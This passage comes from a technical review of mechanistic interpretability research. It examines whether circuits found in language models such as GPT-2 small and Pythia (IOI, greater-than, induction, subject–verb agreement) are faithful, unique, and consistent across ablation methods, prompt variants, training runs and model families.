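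| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit's failures are not very surprising. A circuit that reaches 87% of the model's logit difference on average will probably score below the model on most prompts. Self-repair also makes independence hard to achieve, since other heads can partly compensate for the ones removed. Passing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes the first two tests if the data don't reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

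The published IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

Knockout results can be misleading. When researchers used counterfactual values, knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead.

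### How the ablation changes the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit with several reasonable variations on the original method. They ablated edges instead of whole heads, used counterfactual values instead of averages, and ablated at all token positions instead of only those outside the circuit. The faithfulness score, originally 87%, ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. Scores on individual prompts varied even more, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

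A compiled model shows why there may be no right answer. Its program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x, and one of the model's edges carries information only about token positions. Positions are the same in the original and counterfactual prompts, so replacing that edge's value with its counterfactual value changes nothing, and by this test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so by that test the edge is essential.

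Conmy and colleagues scored their search methods against the edges required under zero ablation, although the methods themselves used counterfactual values. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based versions of the methods against the list of edges required under counterfactual ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. Prompts alone therefore don't determine a circuit, and researchers must also specify the ablation and the metric. On IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation includes the components that lead the model to predict a name, while one found with mean ablation can omit them because the average activations already carry that information. Later studies have often varied the ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, ran their main comparison with counterfactual values, averages and zeros.

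### Many circuits that pass

More than one circuit can pass a faithfulness test, even when the prompts, ablation and metric are fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to check every candidate. According to the summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained MLPs on Boolean functions and found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. These numbers grew sharply with network size.

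Two algorithms can produce the same behaviour through different intermediate steps. For example, a circuit could compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and searched its last few layers. These layers have three, three, three and one units, with only 21 connections between them, but they contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers have any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

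These networks are nothing like a language model, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They used mask learning with zero ablation. The first search rewards correct answers, a small number of edges, and poor performance by the edges it leaves out. The second search adds a penalty for reusing the edges in the first circuit, $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

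where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model and $\sigma(l_e)$, a value between 0 and 1, reflects how likely the search is to keep edge $e$. On IOI, this produced two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both preferred the right name on 100% of prompts. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap is about twice what chance would give, but still tiny.

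The penalty isn't the only cause. In 20 searches without it that differed only in the mask's random starting values, the circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all the circuits. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 90%.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose four edges add 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 to the right name's lead over the wrong one. The first and last together add 1.3, and so do the middle two. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of edges, so near-matches become unavoidable, and small differences don't matter if the right name has a comfortable lead. Their proof applies to a simplified transformer that has no normalisation and in which the edges' effects add up.

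They then looked for a common core by searching the 11 shared edges, which still gave over 90% accuracy, for the smallest subset that worked. They found a circuit of three edges, running from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. On its own, this circuit gave the right name the higher score 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none of them is indispensable.

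The evidence for the three edges together is stronger. Removing them from the circuits found with the overlap penalty cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. When the researchers banned all three from the start, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the prompts by the order of the names. I think this is a weak counterexample, because the right name is always in the same position within each group, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing the name in that position.

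### Did the search find a mechanism or build one?

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal operation, but their results don't quite establish this. The edges left after removing circuit A perform at chance, even though they include 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in circuit B. Either B depends on the few edges it shares with A, in which case the 4.1% overlap understates how much the circuits have in common, or B works only when some 30,000 other edges are switched off and so may not perform IOI in the intact model.

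Mask learning can adjust more than 32,000 switches, so there is a serious possibility that it assembles useful parts of GPT-2 into a new solution.

The three-edge circuit may be an example. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally suppress "Mary", the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, because "John" occurs twice, and this would leave "Mary" ahead. I infer this from earlier work on the head, not from an experiment. If this is right, the circuit uses the head to solve the task in a way the full model doesn't. It would still not explain why removing any two of the three edges from the full model cut accuracy to about 31%, a surprisingly large drop for edges that mostly serve a head that suppresses the right answer.

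The training goal also affects how much the circuits overlap. Using another mask-learning method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained to pick the right name with circuits trained to match all of the model's output probabilities. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% for the first goal and 34% for the second. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from training circuits only to give the right answer, which many subnetworks can do, rather than to reproduce the model's own behaviour.

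One useful control would be to run the same search on a model with random, untrained weights. If it also found small circuits with near-perfect accuracy there, that accuracy would be weak evidence of what GPT-2 had learned. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bayat Makou and colleagues include this control in their main experiments. The "random" runs in the first study start the mask from random values on the trained model, and those in the second use random sets of edges. If the search found no such circuits in the untrained model, that would be reassuring but not decisive, because a trained model contains components for copying names and detecting repetition that a search could recombine. Another useful control would be to train masks for a task that the full model can't do.

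The objection resolves only part of the problem, because ACDC's circuits also vary, even though ACDC doesn't train anything towards the right answer. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. That shared core is much larger than the one mask learning found, but about half of a typical circuit still depended on the arbitrary testing order.

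### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to investigate what such differences mean. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

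In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.37, but circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.39, and these worked equally well on each other's prompts. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The researchers also added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and 73 on the others. The extra edges were useful but not specialised for particular words. Circuits from different bands were similarly interchangeable on a second task, subject–verb agreement.

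The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits, so the gap may be due more to size than to a difference in method.

The way researchers run a circuit can hide these differences. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component (component level) instead of only the selected edges (edge level). In the largest model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at component level, a gap of 85 points. The smallest gap was 22 points, in the 70-million-parameter model. A component-level test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect because it restores the missing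 connections. But edge-level tests don't always give lower scores. Miller and colleagues got higher ones for the IOI circuit because they measured logit difference, which can exceed the full model's, while accuracy on this copying task has little room to do so.

To check that their method does not always report interchangeable circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. One cue means the model should copy the word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers.

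| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different samples | 0.79 | Yes, with 99.9% of the accuracy |
| Different rules | 0.21 (0.14 expected from size alone) | No, the rule-specific edges gave no benefit |

The procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct. The researchers acknowledge that it might miss subtler competition between mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model. They also tested each edge as a whole, although it could carry different information at different token positions.

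Much of the case for circuits still holds despite these findings. All 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and removing a circuit's edges from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. The edges therefore matter, though a different set might have worked as well. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the circuits they found as causally relevant, but not as the only explanation of the behaviour.

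Repeated searches agreed on the two-step copying mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had worked out from the weights, but disagreed about many of the connections around it. The core common to all five conditions contained a disproportionate share of the previous-token and induction heads, including all 25 heads in the largest model that showed the characteristic induction pattern. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, though. If two routes do the same job, different runs may keep different ones, and the intersection loses both. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between that core and a full circuit.

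Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that most extractions select. They are more cautious than Chen and colleagues about interpreting the differences that remain between the extracted circuits. Their evidence shows that ACDC is unstable and that different small subgraphs can do the same job. Researchers would need to ablate several of these circuits in the same model, and see whether the others keep working, to find out whether the model itself contains several independent routes.

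## Does a circuit still hold when the prompts change?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using 15 sentence templates, but GPT-2 small can also complete many sentences that don't fit them. The circuit might explain how the model completes those sentences too, or only how it completes sentences that fit the templates. The original tests don't show which, because their prompts came from the same templates used to find the circuit.

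### Repeating the answer

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name even when both names occur twice, which the rule about removing duplicates can't explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two new kinds of prompt. One repeats the answer once, by inserting "Mary was happy" into the story about the store before John gives the drink. The other also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs more often than "John".

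| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With "Mary" repeated once, the full model still ranks the right name above the wrong one about 89% of the time. Surprisingly, the original circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain. On the last set of prompts, its logit difference is 2.6 times the model's.

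Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", because that was the only repeated name in the original templates. To test the circuit, researchers replace all other activations with averages, including these heads' outputs at the second "Mary". Because only that one position is kept, the S-inhibition heads receive a signal that "John" is a repeat but none that "Mary" is, so they steer the name movers away from "John" every time. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

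When the researchers restored ten missing edges from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell to 77% of the model's. Restoring ten more from the third "Mary" gave 78% on the longer prompts. They also repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. So all 26 heads carry over, but the original circuit, which ties each head to particular positions, does not.

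It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The rule about duplicates doesn't explain why S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps the model choose. It also doesn't explain why the model does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first.

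### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on ordinary prompts from its own templates without the failures showing in an average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures in three tasks. For each task, it ran the published circuit on all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactuals, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. In the first two columns below, any prompt could be paired with any counterfactual. In the last column, prompts and counterfactuals were matched as in the original datasets, so an IOI counterfactual had the same place and object as its prompt.

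| Task | Average, any counterfactual | Worst, any counterfactual | Average, matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The circuit did worst on the IOI prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". This measure is stricter than the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues didn't try to explain why the model predicts a name at all. But matching the counterfactuals didn't remove the failures. The worst matched pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and in the worst cases the circuit confidently predicted the wrong name from the prompt or a name from the counterfactual.

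Many of the IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Gender is another possible explanation. In all ten of the worst unmatched pairs, the answer is a woman's name and the counterfactual contains only men's names, though four of the ten are also about a basketball.

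The docstring circuit failed more obviously. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same counterfactual, a function with an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt. Some component outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence the answer.

The greater-than circuit held up well. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. Most of these cases paired a late start year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with a counterfactual ending in "01", which allows nearly all of them. One would expect the circuit and the model to disagree most on such pairs.

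### A separate circuit for each prompt

Averaging over prompts could hide differences in how the model handles them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead used a method called ACC++, which traces a circuit for a single prompt and needs no counterfactual. They used it to study why each attention head attends where it does.

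A head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ depends on the residual streams at both positions, $x_d$ and $x_s$, and on the head's QK matrix. A standard decomposition splits that matrix into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$:

$$\text{score}_{ds}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

An earlier component can raise the score by writing along one of the $u_k$ at the first position or one of the $v_k$ at the second. The tracing then works as follows:

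1. Choose a head and a pair of positions, such as name mover 9.9 attending from the final "to" to "Mary".
2. Split the residual stream at "to" into what each earlier component added.
3. Split each of these contributions again, into its parts along the directions $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove candidates one by one, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

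Suppose the head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.80 and the threshold is 0.30. If removing the top candidate lowers the weight to 0.55 and then removing the second lowers it to 0.25, the trace keeps those two. The same procedure finds the signals at "Mary", using the directions $v_k$. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards, tracing every head it reaches. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

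Franco and colleagues traced circuits for many IOI prompts and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first, and the template's wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small groups according to the template's wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 small mostly contain the same heads, but name mover 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that a language model labeled as the second item in a parallel pair. Name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of this signal. When the answer is the first of the two names, that signal can't identify it, and the trace shows vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure.

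The researchers describe these as distinct mechanisms, but GPT-2 small may have one mechanism with two settings. If so, the position signal, which steers the name movers away from either the first name or the second, would have to point in opposite directions for the two name orders. The summed signals that reach head 9.9 do point in roughly opposite directions. The labels aren't reliable enough to settle which reading is right, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small got a label that passed a test against chance, and the researchers call the labels suggestive. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, which would be a serious gap for any task that relies on those layers.

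Prompts in different languages gave similar results. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits grouped first by the order of the names and only then by language. The circuits used largely the same heads in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages shared more signals, although this finding is based on only six pairs of languages.

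Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each prompt, using their edge-scoring method. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates split into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Training models with far fewer nonzero weights didn't clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

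Some changes of wording matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines models that grade text. Paraphrasing the instructions changed a circuit's edges about as much as drawing a different sample of prompts did, while renaming the labels of the prompt's fields changed them noticeably more. Asking for a different kind of answer had an even larger effect. One model rated two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The circuits for the two formats shared a core in the middle and later layers but had separate branches near the output. In that model, 3 of the 17 heads the researchers analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only yes-or-no answers.

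### Two mechanisms in one circuit

If a dataset does contain prompts that the model handles in different ways, one might hope that a low faithfulness score would give this away. Rai and colleagues showed that it doesn't. They took pairs of tasks that clearly need different circuits, mixed their prompts half and half, and searched for a single circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. These are the faithfulness scores for one pair in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

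| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture performs as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's own task. It is mostly the two specialised circuits combined, although its performance could be mistaken for evidence of one general mechanism. Of its edges, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Other pairs of tasks, models and search methods gave similar results.

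A researcher who fills several templates with names and calls the result one task may be mixing different tasks without realizing it. The differences would be smaller and easier to miss than those between sums and sentences about boxes, and the score would not reveal them.

### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between prompts by writing 32 variants of four standard tasks. Some changed the complexity (three people instead of two), some the syntax (passive instead of active) and some the subject matter (single letters instead of names). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. They tested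 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The largest drops were in entity binding. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts that asked for that object and 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth. Faithfulness declined steadily as the positions got further apart.

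Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals reflect that task more than circuits in general. The circuits for sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform, transferred every time. The IOI circuits transferred both ways in only 3 of 21 pairs.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret than failure in both directions. A circuit for adding three numbers might contain everything needed to add two, while the circuit for adding two can't add three, as happened in one of the Llama examples. The two variants then share a mechanism, and the harder one adds something to it. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because if one variant only needed a more elaborate version of the other's circuit, the more elaborate circuit should have worked on both.

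The overlap between circuits didn't reliably indicate whether they transferred. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues had also found copying circuits that were interchangeable despite sharing well under half their edges. So a difference in edges alone doesn't show that a model uses a different mechanism. The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues report between groups of templates is more striking, because circuits within each group did agree, so noise can't fully explain it. When they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular ones. But that is a single case, and they didn't systematically test whether circuits from one group work on the other.

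A loss of faithfulness on new prompts is stronger evidence, because it shows that the selected edges can't reproduce the model's behavior there, but it isn't conclusive either. The original IOI circuit was badly unfaithful when "Mary" occurred three times, even though the model was using the same heads, because the circuit left out some positions. A fixed limit of 5% of the edges could also exclude edges that matter only for some prompt variants.

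Some components that reappear on new prompts may be ones the model needs for almost anything, not just the task being studied. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were very consistent across examples of a task, but ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent across its examples.

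Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt separately, keeps the edges that account for 99% of that prompt's total score, compresses the resulting list to 20 numbers and clusters the prompts by similarity. Any standard search can then find a circuit for each cluster.

This separated different tasks perfectly. It also worked on the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction: all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups, so grouping seems to help most where the differences are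 already large. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know.

### From artificial prompts to ordinary text

All the new prompts so far are artificial. Induction is the mechanism with the best record of transfer, and there is some evidence that it carries over to natural text. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) searched for induction heads using 2,000 sequences in which a random pair of tokens A B occurs once and A occurs again at the end. In OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters with about 1 billion active at a time, four heads attended to B at least 50 times as much as to a typical position.

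Xu then ablated these four heads on web text, at positions where the correct next token had occurred earlier in the passage. This lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers, and the effect on the correct token's logit was 13.5 times as large. Ablating induction heads in Pythia-410M had an effect in the same direction.

The contrast was much weaker on the artificial sequences. OLMoE got only 4.8% of them right before any heads were removed. Removing the four heads reduced this to zero, but removing random heads also reduced it to 1.3%. The control is also noisy, since results varied considerably depending on which random heads were removed. The web-text result shows that the four heads matter when a word recurs, but not that they only copy, and Xu didn't separate them from the function-vector heads that confound other ablations.

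A circuit for subject–verb agreement has been tested more broadly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, using pairs of prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Ten neurons at the subject encode whether it is plural, the head carries this information to the last word of the prompt, and eight neurons there adjust the scores of the verbs.

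They measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they replace the circuit's activations with those from a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. A sufficiency of 100% means the preference moves as far as it would if they changed the subject itself.

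| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 78% | 83% |
| With a relative clause about the subject | 86% | 89% |
| With a relative clause that has its own subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit works almost as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on the templates it came from. This is probably the clearest case of a circuit found on artificial prompts that also works on natural ones. The exception is that the circuit fails when the researchers make a small grammatical change, adding an adverb to the end of the prompt, just before the verb.

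These scores aren't comparable with the faithfulness scores of Rai and colleagues, because a faithfulness test ablates the rest of the model, whereas both of these tests leave it running. A circuit can therefore score well here without being able to produce the behaviour alone. Yao and colleagues say that what they found isn't the complete mechanism, and that a second head also carries some of the information. Their result may still explain how different templates could have different circuits in a search by edges, yet share a route for the one piece of information that matters. However, Wu and colleagues found their separate groups in a different model.

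*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests whether a circuit can predict where a model will fail. It locates a circuit using sums written in numerals, which models handle best, and measures how strongly the same kind of problem engages it in three verbal formats. The strength of engagement accounted for which formats were harder, which models handled them best and which individual problems a model got right. It predicted success at least as well as classifiers trained on thousands of examples. A model could still fail when it engaged the numeral circuit, but when it didn't, it almost always got the verbal problem wrong, so no separate mechanism for words seems to have taken over.

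## Do other models use the same circuits?

Most of what researchers know about the IOI circuit comes from one model, GPT-2 small. Another model could use "the same circuit" in three senses. It could follow the same algorithm, which detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. It could also use the same types of head for these steps, such as name movers, or even heads in the same positions, such as head 6 in layer 9. The algorithm seems to carry over to other models best, and the particular heads worst.

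### Retraining the same model

The heads often change even when researchers train the same architecture twice. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds, on simple stories mixed with prompts that state a secret code and later ask for it. Every run learned to retrieve the code, but Xu's method picked out a different set of heads each time. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, the heads were in the last two of the eight layers, and removing four of them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. The locations weren't completely unrelated, because removing the first run's four heads from the second model lowered its accuracy about as much as removing its own four.

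Which heads become induction heads also varies between training runs. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that three runs of a 144-head model produced 12 induction heads in total, and no two runs had one in common. Runs that started from the weights of a single model trained on English text agreed much more, with an average overlap of 0.83. The starting weights therefore seem to strongly influence which heads become induction heads.

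This matters if researchers want to learn about a subject by studying a model of it. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. It argues that a circuit found in that model shouldn't count as an explanation of the disease unless the circuit reappears when researchers retrain the model.

### Reusing heads for a second task

The same heads in a single model can serve different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small performed too poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters).

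A search for the IOI circuit in the larger model found all the same types of head, but the negative name mover behaved differently. It attended to the second "John" and lowered that name's logit, which helped the model instead of hindering it.

On the colour prompts, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Content gatherer heads then carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, where mover heads use it to find and copy the colour. In IOI, the mover heads instead receive a signal about what to avoid. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were used in both.

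The greater-than circuit in the same model shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit, and a circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of 16, so the 78% overlap isn't simply because a few heads matter for every task. But Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task partly because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so 78% is probably much higher than the overlap between a typical pair of tasks.

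They also tested whether the shared heads interact in the same way. GPT-2 medium always output one of the three listed colours, but it was the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced three of these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The researchers had to supply the wrong answers, so this isn't a way to make the model better at the task. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Redirecting only the S-inhibition heads provides better evidence. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

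The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still played the same role on the colour prompts, but other heads had larger direct effects on the answer. This preliminary check didn't trace the full circuits.

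### Training and scale

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits for IOI and three other tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model never learned IOI.

Heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model kept its ability because other heads compensated.

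To find out whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step the expected heads accounted for:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads' route}}{\text{effect of ablating all earlier heads' routes to the same place}}$$

Suppose ablating the S-inhibition heads' route to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.4, and ablating every earlier head's route to the name movers lowers it by 2.0. The score is then 1.4/2.0, or 70%. In the real models, scores were generally above 50% at every step and stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. Scores for the heads that write the answer were above 70%.

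This is good evidence that the algorithm can persist, at least in outline, when the heads that carry it out change. However, a score of 50% means that something else could account for the other half, and the test used only 70 IOI prompts. All the models also came from one family with the same training data, so the data could explain why models of different sizes learned similar solutions.

Some details did vary between models. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads helped by lowering the wrong name's score, as in GPT-2 medium. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

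### A type of head that recurs

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) provides the best evidence that different model families share a type of head. A successor head turns an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". To find these heads, the researchers passed each item through the model's first MLP layer and then through a head's OV matrix. They counted a head as a successor head if the correct next item scored higher than all others in the sequence for more than half of the items tested. The items included numbers, days, months and letters. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

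The heads also use similar representations. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of a numeral from the first MLP layer's output. The classifier also worked on 94 of 102 items that weren't numerals, classifying "February" as a 2, for example. The researchers found similar structure in other models. But they couldn't control the head's output for days or letters by adding and subtracting these digit features, so the features are only part of the mechanism.

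A head can pass this test even if much of its benefit to prediction comes from other behavior. On 128 passages of ordinary text, succession accounted for about 38% of how much the Pythia model's successor head improved predictions. The same head also helped complete acronyms.

### Three models that do IOI differently

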